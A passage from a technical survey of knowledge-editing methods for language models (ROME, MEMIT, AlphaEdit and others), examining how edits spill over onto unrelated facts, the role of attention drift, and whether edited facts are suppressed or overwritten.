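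An early warning came from Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. They used ROME to move the Louvre to Rome in GPT-2 medium, and found that mentioning the Louvre then led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They called such associations "loud facts". To measure the effect, they put the edited statement in front of each neighborhood prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They called the new test CounterFact+. In GPT-J, the share of prompts passed changed as follows:

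| GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |

The added sentence contains the false object, so it misleads even the unedited model. But it does much more harm after ROME or MEMIT, and it reverses the ranking of the methods. The test shows that naming the edited entity can trigger errors that the original test misses, but it doesn't measure spillover directly because the questions are about other entities.

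### Two tests about the edited entity

Two later measures ask about the edited entity directly. Both compare two probabilities in the edited model, for a relation $r'$ that the edit shouldn't affect:

$$P'(o_{\text{old}} \mid s, r') > P'(o_* \mid s, r')$$

Here $s$ is the edited subject, $o_*$ is the edited object, and $o_{\text{old}}$ is the answer that the edit should leave unchanged. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model passes the prompt "The color of the Eiffel Tower is" if it ranks the old answer above "New York". The score is the percentage of prompts the model passes.

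In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu and colleagues call their version R-Specificity. Wang and colleagues call theirs the Relation Score. The formula is the same, but the two tests differ in nearly everything else:

| | R-Specificity | Relation Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer that should survive | The unedited model's top prediction | The true answer |
| Prompts | Written by hand for people, places, organizations and products | Taken from existing data, with a filter by GPT-4 |
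| Relations | None that occur in CounterFact | Other attributes of the entity, if GPT-4 judges them unrelated |
| Edits | 10,000 for GPT-2 XL, 2,000 for GPT-J, 1,000 for Llama 2 7B | 1,683 for each model |

R-Specificity uses the model's own top prediction, so every unedited model scores 100. After single edits with ROME, the score was 41.1 for GPT-2 XL, 48.5 for GPT-J and 53.6 for Llama 2 7B. PMET, which Liu and colleagues adapted to edit a single layer, did slightly better, with 47.6 for GPT-2 XL and 55.6 for GPT-J. MEMIT scored 61.3 on 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, but its edits carried over to only 79.5% of paraphrases, against 96.4% for ROME. Because of this trade-off, a bad editor can look safe, as with constrained fine-tuning, which scored 99.7 in Llama 2 7B although only 24.2% of its edits succeeded.

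The Relation Score fell further. Wang and colleagues tested five models:

| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 85.7 | 19.3 | 22.2 | 28.7 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 79.7 | 11.9 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.7 | 29.4 | 17.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.9 | 34.9 | 15.9 | 43.2 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 83.8 | 15.1 | 35.2 | 12.3 |

Every edited model scored less than half of what it had scored before the edit. Neither model size nor choice of method reliably prevented this drop, and each of the three methods did worst in at least one model. GPT-J's Neighborhood Score fell only from 82.4 to 80.3 under ROME.

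The damage also occurs when the edits include real facts. On 2,532 further records, which included recent facts from Wikipedia, ROME lowered the Relation Score from 68.2 to 18.8. Methods that don't use the subject's key also damage unrelated attributes. WISE, which stores edits in a side memory, scored 25.2 on GPT-J, and MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes, scored 24.5. Both also damaged other subjects more than ROME did, so they may be less selective overall.

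### Why the two GPT-J scores differ

After editing with ROME, GPT-J scores 48.5 on one measure and 11.9 on the other. The different starting points explain little of this gap, because GPT-J kept 48.5% of its unedited score on the first measure and 15% on the second. The edits were also much alike, since both groups used ROME's original settings and more than 99% of their edits succeeded. The gap must come mostly from the facts and questions they used.

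R-Specificity and the Relation Score probably differ partly because they compare the edited object with different answers. As an invented example, suppose an edit makes the edited object 100 times as likely relative to every other answer. An answer that was 1,000 times as likely as the edited object stays ahead, but one that was only ten times as likely falls behind. R-Specificity uses the unedited model's top prediction, which has the largest lead. The Relation Score uses the true answer, which unedited GPT-J gave an average probability of only 8.8%. In about a fifth of the prompts, the true answer was already less likely than the edited object before the edit.

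The choice of entities may also matter. Half of Wang and colleagues' facts come from a dataset of entities chosen from heavily viewed Wikipedia pages, and edits to well-connected entities may do more damage. Neither group tested the same edited models on both sets of questions, so the size of each effect is unknown.

These scores can barely be compared across papers. On GPT-J, MEND had an R-Specificity of 99.2 in one paper but a Relation Score of 24.5 in another. The papers evidently used different versions of MEND, because its scores on other subjects were also far apart (53.8 and 11.8).

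### Changes that a pairwise score misses

Liu and colleagues illustrate spillover with Lionel Messi. After ROME changed his native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, the model named his club as Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona. The model could still pass their R-Specificity test, which only checks whether Barcelona is more likely than the edited object, "Chinese".

A pairwise score can also exaggerate an edit's effect, since the edited object may become more probable than the true answer without becoming the model's top prediction. But this seems to be the smaller problem for the Relation Score. After ROME's edits to GPT-J, the edited object had an average probability of 48.4% on questions about unrelated attributes, compared with 3.3% for the true answer.

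Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had seen the first problem coming. In their Louvre example, the edit to Rome also made "Vatican" more likely, which a comparison of Paris with Rome can't detect. They therefore measured how far the whole distribution over next tokens had moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{P'(w)}$$

The sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and $P$ and $P'$ are its probabilities before and after the edit. Adding the edited statement to the prompt raised this divergence about elevenfold for single MEMIT edits to GPT-J and 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used KL divergence and a comparison of top-ranked tokens, also because scores based on correct answers miss shifts elsewhere in the distribution.

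KL divergence doesn't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. For example, it counts a shift in probability from "brown" to "bronze" as a change, even though the model is hardly worse for it. The most direct measure for individual facts is exact match, which checks whether the model still gives its old answer. However, using exact match makes it much more important to decide which answers should stay the same.

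### Which attributes count as unrelated

Messi's club may be related to his native language, since native speakers of Chinese are more likely than native speakers of Spanish to play for a Chinese club. Someone who knew nothing else about Messi would be right to change their guess about his club on learning that his native language was Chinese. The edit that changed Marco Reus's nationality to British also changed his wife's, and her nationality may likewise be related to his.

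But a correlation is a better reason to revise a guess than to give up a well-supported fact. Many texts state directly that Messi played for Barcelona, and his native language has no bearing on whether those texts are right. Whether the new answer is an error therefore depends partly on whether the model knew the old one or was guessing. R-Specificity doesn't separate these cases. It accepts any top prediction, however uncertain or wrong. (Before the edit, GPT-2 XL gave Messi's native language as "Argentine".)

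Whether other facts should change also depends on what the edit is supposed to mean. If it corrects one mistaken entry, everything else should stay the same. If it describes an imaginary world in which Messi grew up speaking Chinese, his career might well have gone differently. Similarly, Pierre Curie probably would not have discovered radium if he had been a physician all his life, but he still would have if he were a physicist whom someone had mislabeled as a physician. Benchmarks that use invented facts rarely specify which meaning applies.

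Researchers have separated related from unrelated attributes in several ways. Liu and colleagues used relations that never occur in CounterFact. This keeps the test questions from overlapping with the edited relations, but it doesn't make the attributes independent, as Messi's club shows. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each pair of facts was related or unrelated, without defining either term. If an edit changes the chemist Carl Bosch's citizenship from German to Canadian, they would leave his birthplace out of the test, since it might reasonably change, and keep his gender in.

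*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) uses a language model to write the questions. For an edit to the British head of state, these might be about the country's geography, currency or history. The instructions exclude questions about who holds political office, since other edits in the same batch may change those facts. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses a simpler criterion from the RippleEdits benchmark, which requires the model's outputs for the same subject and other relations to stay the same.

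This uncertainty affects pairwise scores less than exact-match scores. In a pairwise test, a model fails a prompt only if it ranks the edited object above the old answer, and the edited object is usually the wrong kind of answer. "Chinese" can't be the name of Messi's club, and "New York" can't be the color of a tower, however closely the attributes are correlated. Answers that a correlation might justify, such as Shanghai Shenhua, usually don't count as failures in a pairwise test. The main exceptions are pairs of relations with the same kind of answer, such as citizenship and birthplace, which the GPT-4 filter is meant to remove. Exact-match scores count every changed answer as damage, including changes that a reasonable person might make.

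### Spillover among random facts

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, largely avoided this problem by training models on artificial facts. They built two knowledge graphs, each with 200 entities and 50 relations. In one, an Erdős–Rényi graph, every pair of entities was equally likely to be linked. In the other, a Barabási–Albert graph, a few entities had very many links and most had few, as in the real world. In these graphs, no fact about an entity follows from another, so a changed answer is hard to explain as a sensible inference.

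Every entity and relation had five names, each a single token, and every fact was a sequence of three tokens for subject, relation and object. Takahashi and colleagues trained 6-, 12- and 24-layer models with the GPT-2 architecture on 20% of these sequences. The models gave the right answer for at least 99% of all the sequences, including those with combinations of names they hadn't seen. The researchers used ROME to edit the first layer, where tracing had located the largest effect.

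The table shows the percentage of facts that stayed the same after an edit. The last two columns show results for the same edits, measured by a pairwise score and by exact match.

| Graph and layers | Same relation, other subjects (exact) | Same subject (pairwise) | Same subject (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 6 | 100.0 | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 12 | 99.8 | 89.8 | 39.6 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 24 | 99.1 | 84.0 | 35.9 |
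| Barabási–Albert, 6 | 99.9 | 82.7 | 47.6 |
| Barabási–Albert, 12 | 99.9 | 82.3 | 24.8 |
| Barabási–Albert, 24 | 99.8 | 48.9 | 16.5 |

ROME left nearly all facts about other subjects intact, but it destroyed between 43% and 83% of the other facts about the edited subject. The damage grew with the number of layers in both graphs.

The pairwise score, which compares only the old answer and the edited object, doesn't capture much of this change. In the 12-layer Barabási–Albert model, the old answer still scored higher than the edited object for 82% of the subject's other facts, but the model gave the old answer for only 25%. For more than half of the facts, therefore, the model ranked some third entity first. In Wang and colleagues' results, by contrast, the most common wrong answer was the edited object itself.

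An edit can damage many of an entity's other facts even when the model hasn't absorbed the new fact well enough to recall it under other wordings. In the 24-layer Erdős–Rényi model, the edit worked for only 17% of the relation's other names, but it changed 64% of the subject's other facts.

Takahashi and colleagues then measured how much the edit added to the MLP's output. For a key $k$, this "update magnitude" is

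$$m(k) = g(k)\,\lVert v_* - Wk_* \rVert$$

in the notation used above for ROME, apart from the sign. In the 6-layer Erdős–Rényi model, it averaged 19.2 for facts about the edited subject and 3.8 for facts with the same relation but other subjects. It was higher for the edited subject in all six models, and Takahashi and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why the damage was concentrated there.

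The explanation works poorly for the deeper models. In the 24-layer Barabási–Albert model, the average change was 5.9 for the edited subject and 4.7 for other subjects, about 80% as large. Yet the other subjects kept 99.8% of their facts, while the edited subject kept 16.5%. The averages don't show whether the small difference in magnitude was decisive or the later layers responded to the change very differently depending on the subject.

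### What makes damage more likely

The same study looked for properties that predict the damage. One was the edited subject's degree, or number of links in the graph. In the Barabási–Albert models, the rank correlation between degree and the accuracy lost after an edit was between 0.82 and 0.94, where 1 means both rank the subjects identically. In the Erdős–Rényi models, it was only 0.26 to 0.33.

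Part of the strong correlation may simply reflect how many facts each subject has. Takahashi and colleagues give one pre-edit accuracy for the whole model, which suggests that they measured the loss over the entire graph. Even if every fact about an edited subject were equally likely to break, editing a subject with more facts would still break more of them. The result is a good reason to take care when editing a prominent entity, but it doesn't show that each fact about that entity is more likely to break.

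The other property is edit intensity, which is how far the edit moves the subject's vector. Larger moves generally went with more damage, with correlations of about 0.3 in the Erdős–Rényi models and of 0.64 and 0.71 in the smaller Barabási–Albert models. In the 24-layer Barabási–Albert model, the correlation was near zero (−0.05). Limiting edit intensity might therefore reduce the damage, but not reliably.

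Takahashi and colleagues also compared the subject's facts that changed with those that didn't. In all six models, facts were more likely to change if their relation's vector was similar to the edited relation's. In the 6-layer Erdős–Rényi model, for example, the average similarity was 0.59 for facts that changed and 0.49 for the rest. This suggests that some spillover is related to the similarity between relations even when the facts themselves are random, although the similarity scores of the two groups may overlap considerably.

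There is only weak evidence that an answer is easier to change when its object density is high, meaning that many other answers have vectors close to it. Takahashi and colleagues describe density as consistently higher for the facts that changed, but in the 6-layer Erdős–Rényi model it was lower (0.367 against 0.382). In four of the other five models, the difference was 0.01 or less. Only the 24-layer Barabási–Albert model had a sizable gap (0.477 against 0.402).

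The last measure, knowledge distortion, divides the change in the vector that produces the answer by the change in the subject's vector. It was higher for damaged facts in all six models. However, the calculation uses vectors from after the edit, and an answer tends to change when the vector that produces it moves a lot, so this measure describes the damage more than it predicts it.

The study also covers only ROME and small models with the GPT-2 architecture. Its entities are single tokens at the start of the input, so the models never had to assemble an entity from several tokens or interpret it in context. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to real language models. The study still shows that ROME can ruin a model's other facts about an entity when no natural correlation links them to the edit.

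### AlphaEdit and the facts it can't protect

AlphaEdit, a newer method, seems at first to offer a solution. It collects keys for knowledge that should survive, places them in the columns of a matrix $K_0$, and allows only weight changes $\Delta$ that satisfy

$$\Delta K_0 = 0$$

The edited layer then returns the same output as before for every key in $K_0$. But this can't protect other facts that have the same key as the edit. If the subject's key $k_*$ were in $K_0$, the condition would force $\Delta k_* = 0$, and the edit would do nothing. AlphaEdit can protect facts about Messi's teammates, but it can't protect his language from an edit to his club when the relation comes after his name, because both facts then share a key.

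Measurements agree with the algebra. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edited GPT-J with five methods and checked nearby facts from RippleEdits that should have stayed the same, such as a player's nationality after a change of team. It counted a fact as broken if the model got it right before the edit and wrong afterwards.

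| Method | Facts broken (%) |
|---|---|
| GLAME | 54.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.9 |
| ROME | 65.9 |
| PMET | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 71.2 |

AlphaEdit did the most damage of the five. Even GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to identify what else an edit should change, broke more than half of the facts. These figures may understate the problem, because the formula divides by all the facts that should survive, including those the model already got wrong, which can't count as broken. They may also overstate it, because the measure requires an exact match and so may count some changes that a correlation would justify.

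GPT-J dates from 2021, so the result is better evidence about AlphaEdit than about current models. Huang and colleagues also tested their own editing method on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but they compared broken facts across the five existing methods only on GPT-J.

Huang and colleagues also found that methods broke facts more often when the facts' keys were closer to the edited key, as the algebra predicts. The clearest pattern was that facts whose keys lay close together broke more often than facts in sparser regions. They note that these are correlations in naturally occurring data, since they didn't vary how close the keys were.

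## How attention carries the edited object into other answers

An edit changes the vector at "Tower", but the model's answer comes from the vector at the last position of the prompt, and only attention can carry information between positions. So when an edited model gives the tower's color as New York, attention heads must have carried something from the name to the last position that leads to that answer. Wang and colleagues, whose Relation Score measures this kind of spillover, also traced how it happens, mostly in GPT-J after ROME edits.

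### Two effects of one changed vector

At the last position, an attention head outputs a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i A_i\, M x_i, \qquad A_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$, $M$ is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies from $x_i$, and $A_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$. The weights add up to 1. Each depends on a score $s_i$, which the head computes from $x_i$ and the vector at the last position.

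Changing the vector at "Tower" can therefore change both the content that a head copies from the name, $Mx_i$, and the score, so the head may give the name more or less weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives "Tower" 10% of its attention and an edit raises the score by 3. The odds grow by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, and the weight rises to 69%, so the head copies about seven times as much from the name. The weight left for all the other tokens, including "color", falls from 90% to 31%.

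Attention drift is a rise of this kind in attention from later positions to the edited entity's token after an edit. In the earlier Messi example, each reader responded to the edit with a fixed strength. With attention drift, the edit also strengthens their responses.

### Copying states from the edited model into the original

To find where the wrong answers arise, Wang and colleagues ran the edited model on a prompt and recorded the outputs of its MLP and attention parts. Then they ran the unedited model on the same prompt, replacing some of its outputs with the recorded ones, at one token and in six consecutive layers at a time. If the correct answer became less likely, the copied outputs carried some of the damage from the edit.

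They report this mainly for prompts like those in CounterFact+, which state the edit and then ask about another entity. On these prompts, the edit lowered the probability of the correct answer by 5.26 percentage points on average. Copying MLP outputs from around layer 5, the edited layer, reproduced up to 4.59 points of this drop. Copying attention outputs at the last token, in the middle and upper layers, reproduced up to 3.74 points. The pattern was similar for prompts about other attributes of the edited entity.

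The two effects add up to more than the total, which makes sense if they are two stages of one route. The edited MLP changes the vector at the name, and attention later carries that change to the last token. Copying the first stage into the unedited model starts the same process, because ROME doesn't alter the attention parameters. Copying the second stage skips the name and still reproduces about 70% of the damage.

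The experiment locates the route but doesn't separate the changed vector's effect on the attention weights from its effect on the content. An attention output combines weights and content, so copying it transfers both effects.

### Attention drift goes with wrong answers

Wang and colleagues next measured how much the edit changed the attention weights alone. For each head, they computed the KL divergence between the last token's attention distributions before and after the edit, then summed the results over heads and the layers that had mattered in the copying experiment. The correlation between this total and the probability of the edited object was 0.62 on questions about other attributes of the edited entity, and 0.49 on questions about other entities with the edited statement in front.

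The change in attention predicts the edited object's probability better than the size of the edit does. The distance that the edit moved the entity's vector had a correlation of only 0.31 with that probability on the first kind of question, and 0.01 on the second. This makes it less likely that a bigger edit simply increases both the change in attention and the probability, without one causing the other.

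Wang and colleagues also tested which part of the change mattered most. In each layer, they took the head whose attention to the last subject token had changed most, then summed these changes across layers. The sum had a correlation of 0.53 with the edited object's probability on other attributes, compared with 0.42 for attention to all other tokens. Summing the changes at the subject token over all heads gave a correlation of 0.50. They conclude that a few heads with excessive attention are the main trigger. The comparison between tokens supports this, but the difference between 0.53 and 0.50 is too small to show that a few heads matter more than the total.

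### Restoring the original attention

The best evidence that drift causes spillover comes from an experiment that restored the original attention weights. Wang and colleagues stored the unedited model's attention weights on each test prompt, then ran the edited model on the same prompt with those weights in ten consecutive layers. The edited vector stayed in place, so the heads still copied changed content from the name, but only with the original weight.

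When the middle and upper layers used the original weights, the probability of the edited object on questions about other attributes fell by 89.6%, and the probability of the correct answer rose by 739.2%. On questions about other entities, the probability of the edited object fell by 54.0%, and that of the correct answer rose by 28.6%.

The 739% increase in the correct answer's probability looks more impressive than it is because that probability started very low. The increase is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The correct answer's average probability after ROME was 3.3%, so a 739% increase would raise it to about 28%, three times the 8.8% in the unedited model. Wang and colleagues may have used a different sample or averaged differently here. The fall of about 90% in the edited object's probability doesn't have this problem and is the more useful result.

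In a finer version of the experiment, they restored only one number per head, the attention score from the last token to the last subject token. This worked almost as well as restoring all the attention weights, so the attention drift that matters is mostly toward the entity's name, as the correlations had suggested.

In GPT-J, most spillover of the edited object depends on how much attention the name attracts. The changed content alone does much less harm. But a low probability for "New York" doesn't mean the model has its old answer back, because an edit can also push a model toward a third answer, as Takahashi and colleagues showed in their artificial-facts experiments. The patching results don't cover that kind of damage.

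### Why edits attract attention

ROME searches for a new value that makes the edited object more likely after the editing prompt. Raising the name's attention score is one way to do this, and the objective doesn't penalize it. Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut.

To test the idea, they made 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL without giving the search any signal about how changing the attention weights would help. The weights could still change as a side effect. The edited object still reached a probability above 95% for about half of the facts, but its probability was often very low for the rest.

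| Facts | Method | Edit success | Success on paraphrases | Other entities, edit stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | Unedited | 18.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| Easy half | ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| Easy half | ROME without the shortcut | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Hard half | Unedited | 14.3 | 13.6 | 54.5 |
| Hard half | ROME | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| Hard half | ROME without the shortcut | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

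ROME needed the shortcut to reach its usual success rate on the hard half of the facts, but not on the easy half, where the shortcut did a lot of damage. Ordinary ROME edits also caused more attention drift for facts that were harder to install without the shortcut (a correlation of 0.75). Wang and colleagues don't establish what makes a fact hard, and they tested the damage only on questions about other entities.

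Other work also suggests that edits strongly link the name to the edited object, largely regardless of the rest of the prompt. According to *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024), editing GPT-J with ROME raised the average probability of the edited object from 0.27% to 41% on questions that require a further step of reasoning. The edited object is typically not a possible answer to these questions.

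*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested edited models on negated prompts. After an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model completes both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and the same sentence ending in "is not" with "English". All nine editing methods tested failed in this way on all four datasets. This is unsurprising for edits that act at the name, because "not" comes after the name.

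### A penalty on attention drift

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to the search for the new value:

$$v_* = \arg\min_z \; \mathcal{L}(z) + \gamma\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h \in H_\ell} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(A_{\ell,h}(S_j)\,\|\,A^{z}_{\ell,h}(S_j)\right)$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}(z)$, is ROME's usual objective. $S_j$ is the editing prompt with a random prefix. $A_{\ell,h}$ is the last token's attention distribution in head $h$ of layer $\ell$ before the edit, and $A^{z}_{\ell,h}$ is the distribution with the new value $z$ in place. The penalty grows as the two distributions diverge, and $\gamma$ sets its strength.

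The penalty applies only to the heads in $H_\ell$. A head belongs to this set if, with the new value in place, it gives the last subject token more attention than any head in that layer did before the edit. For example, if the previous maximum in a layer was 40%, a head that rises from 10% to 30% isn't penalized, but one that rises to 60% is. Wang and colleagues also tried restraining every head, which lowered both edit success and specificity, so some increase in attention is evidently harmless, or even necessary for the edit.

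The table shows SADR's effect on ROME. The last two columns give the edited object's average probability, in percent, on paraphrases of the editing prompt.

| Model | Relation Score, unedited | ROME | ROME with SADR | Paraphrases, ROME | Paraphrases, ROME with SADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 85.7 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 51.8 | 40.6 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 79.7 | 11.9 | 27.8 | 76.9 | 53.7 |
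| Llama 3 8B | 92.7 | 29.4 | 47.7 | 64.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.9 | 34.9 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 53.4 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 83.8 | 15.1 | 34.9 | 74.7 | 59.1 |

SADR raised the Relation Score in every model, and more than doubled it in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. But it recovered only 16% to 36% of the drop that ROME had caused. Even with SADR, edited GPT-J ranked the edited object above the true answer on most questions about other attributes.

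The probability of the edited object on paraphrases fell by 11 to 23 points, so the edit carries over to new wordings with much less confidence. Some of the original confidence was probably excessive. Wang and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, and it is small on their pairwise measure, where the share of paraphrases on which the edited object is more probable than the true one fell by one to three points. Varying $\gamma$ still gave a better balance between success and specificity than changing ROME's learning rate, number of steps or "is a" penalty.

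A stronger penalty doesn't close the gap. On 500 edits to GPT-J, the Relation Score was between 33.8 and 34.1 for every value of $\gamma$ from 0.005 to 0.08, compared with 13.2 without SADR. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the editing prompt. Attention can still drift when someone asks about the tower's color, whereas the patching experiment restored the attention weights on the test question. Wang and colleagues also suggest that edits may erase or obscure some of the model's other knowledge about the entity. If so, no restriction on attention could restore that knowledge.

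SADR also helped WISE and MEND, two methods that don't use the subject's key to make edits. On GPT-J, the Relation Score rose from 25.2 to 36.4 for WISE and from 24.5 to 39.7 for MEND. Excessive attention to the entity is therefore not limited to ROME's algebra, and may be a common result of training a model intensively on one new fact.

### One mask that reverses many edits

If different edits rely on the same mechanism, a single intervention might undo them all. To test this, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a mask $K$ with a 0 or a 1 for each weight in the edited matrix $\hat{W}$. Multiplying the two entry by entry, $\hat{W} \odot K$, sets some weights to zero and keeps the others at their edited values.

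They trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits per model, each with its own edited matrix, under three constraints:

$$\min_K \; D_{\mathrm{KL}} \quad \text{such that} \quad \log\frac{P_K(o)}{P_K(o_*)} \geq 3 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{share of weights removed} \leq 10\%$$

The first constraint, restoration, requires the old object $o$ to be at least $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as the edited object $o_*$. The second, sparsity, limits how much of the matrix the mask can remove. The objective is to minimize the divergence between the masked model's predictions and the unedited model's, which discourages masks that reverse edits by breaking the model. In practice, training penalizes violations of the two constraints rather than ruling them out, and one mask removed 15.3% of the weights.

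For MEMIT, they installed 1,000 edits together and trained the mask on one of the edited layers. They then applied the masks to edits that hadn't been part of the training:

| Method and model | Weights removed (%) | Old object preferred (%) | Same top prediction as unedited model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
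| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old object in at most 7.2% of cases. In Wang and colleagues' data, unedited models preferred the true object to the edited one in only 79% to 91% of cases, so the masks may come fairly close to the effect of removing the edits.

The training and test edits covered the same ten relations, so the mask might have learned which answers are usual for those relations. This is unlikely in GPT-2 XL, where the ROME mask still reversed 77% of edits on ten new relations. In Llama 3.2, the share of edits reversed fell from 79% to 59% on the new relations, so part of that mask's success may depend on the relations used in training.

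The mask also made new edits harder. When Holmov and colleagues kept it active while ROME searched for and installed an edit, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. More than a third of the edits still succeeded, so their conclusion that the masked weights are necessary for editing is too strong. A comparison with a random mask of the same size would also help, because removing any tenth of a layer's weights could make editing harder.

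The reason the mask works is unclear. It concentrates on certain dimensions of the layer's output, and in GPT-2 XL it removes 74.6% of the weights for one of them. Only 18% of the weights it removes had received a large update from ROME, so it doesn't simply remove the largest changes. Zeroing the weights that ROME had changed most also reversed over 90% of edits, but this required removing 30% of the matrix.

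### The split between MLPs and attention

Holmov and colleagues then measured how much each MLP and attention layer added to the score of the old or the edited object at the output. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributed 4.55 to the edited object's score, compared with 0.13 for the corresponding baseline, and contributions from attention rose sharply in the following layers. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's contribution increased only modestly, and the sharp rise in attention came much later, in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed most of the rise in GPT-2 XL and all of it in Llama 3.2.

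MLPs after the edited layer made broadly similar contributions for old and edited facts. Holmov and colleagues infer that these MLPs still process the old knowledge but that attention prevents it from reaching the output. They call this mechanism overattention.

This analysis doesn't measure attention weights. A head's contribution to "New York" can grow either because the head gives the name more weight or because the name's vector now contains more of New York. Wang and colleagues' patching experiment separates these two causes, and its results support a large role for the weights in spillover. But in their experiment without the shortcut, about half of the edits could succeed when the search didn't reward raising attention. Overattention is therefore a common part of how edits work, but probably not essential to all of them.

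*The Anatomy of an Edit*, a separate study, compared each layer's contributions before and after edits in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and a method that states the new fact in the prompt. It likewise found that attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the edited object. But the MLPs joined attention in lowering the old object's probability in the middle layers, so their processing of the old fact had changed. In Llama 2, the MLPs also modestly promoted the edited object.

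Besides its observational comparison, that study tested a way to install new facts without changing any weights. Shifting the attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL made the model give the new answer in 98% of cases, compared with 3% for shifting the MLP outputs. These shifts acted at the last token, so they show that attention outputs there can carry a new answer, but the MLPs at the name could still be important.

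### Suppressed or overwritten

Holmov and colleagues conclude from the mask's success that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts rather than overwrite them. It does seem clear that information about the old facts survives somewhere in the edited model. The mask was made without the 1,700 test facts and can't contain the answers to all of them, so the remaining weights must supply most of the information.

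But this isn't surprising for ROME, which edits a single layer. The edit overwrites the value stored for the subject's key in that layer. Whether the old fact survives the edit depends on how much of it the model can still retrieve from other layers. Hochman and colleagues found that most facts have more than one retrieval route, so the old fact could plausibly survive, whether or not attention is what keeps the old answer from appearing.

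The measure of reversal is also easy to pass. It is another pairwise score, so a masked model can pass even if its answer is neither the old object nor the edited one. The comparison of top predictions is stricter, but it counts any return to the first token the unedited model predicted, even if that token was wrong. Before any edit, the average probability of the old object was 4.5% in GPT-2 XL and 0.0025% in Llama 3.2. So in many cases the mask may have restored the model's earlier behavior without recovering a fact the model would have stated.

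In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed ROME edits without any training or knowledge of what the edits were. They split the edited matrix into rank-one components, ordered by size, and removed the largest few. The model's next token then matched the unedited model's in up to 94% of cases in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. In GPT-2 XL this works because the largest component is almost parallel to ROME's update (a similarity of 0.98), so removing it nearly subtracts the edit.

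Reversing an edit this way can't show whether the edit suppressed the original fact or overwrote it, because subtracting an edit exactly restores the original model in either case. In the three models other than GPT-2 XL, the method was better at removing the new answer than at recovering the old one. In Llama 3, for instance, removing 15 components left the edited output in 6% of cases but restored the original output in only 80%.

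The old answer doesn't always return when an edit fails. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes an edit that changed a model's answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia". After further fine-tuning removed the edit, the model answered "London". This is a single example, and the fine-tuning may have introduced changes of its own.

### Old answers that return in context

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found that the old answer can reappear without any change to the edited weights, which makes suppression easier to establish. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain question but goes back to the old one in certain contexts. For example, after an edit that makes Donald Trump the US president, a model may answer "Joe Biden" again if the prompt first asks whether Biden is the president. In Llama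 3 8B, a Wikipedia summary of the old answer brought that answer back in 55% of test cases after ROME and 73% after AlphaEdit.

These rates don't show how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases where the old answer had already returned after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND.

Researchers traced the old answer to particular attention heads in the later layers. At the entity's name, the edited object still ranked above the old one in the early layers, so the old answer entered at the last token position. When they set the outputs of these heads to zero in Llama 3 after ROME edits, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%, while the edited object's rose only from 16% to 21%.

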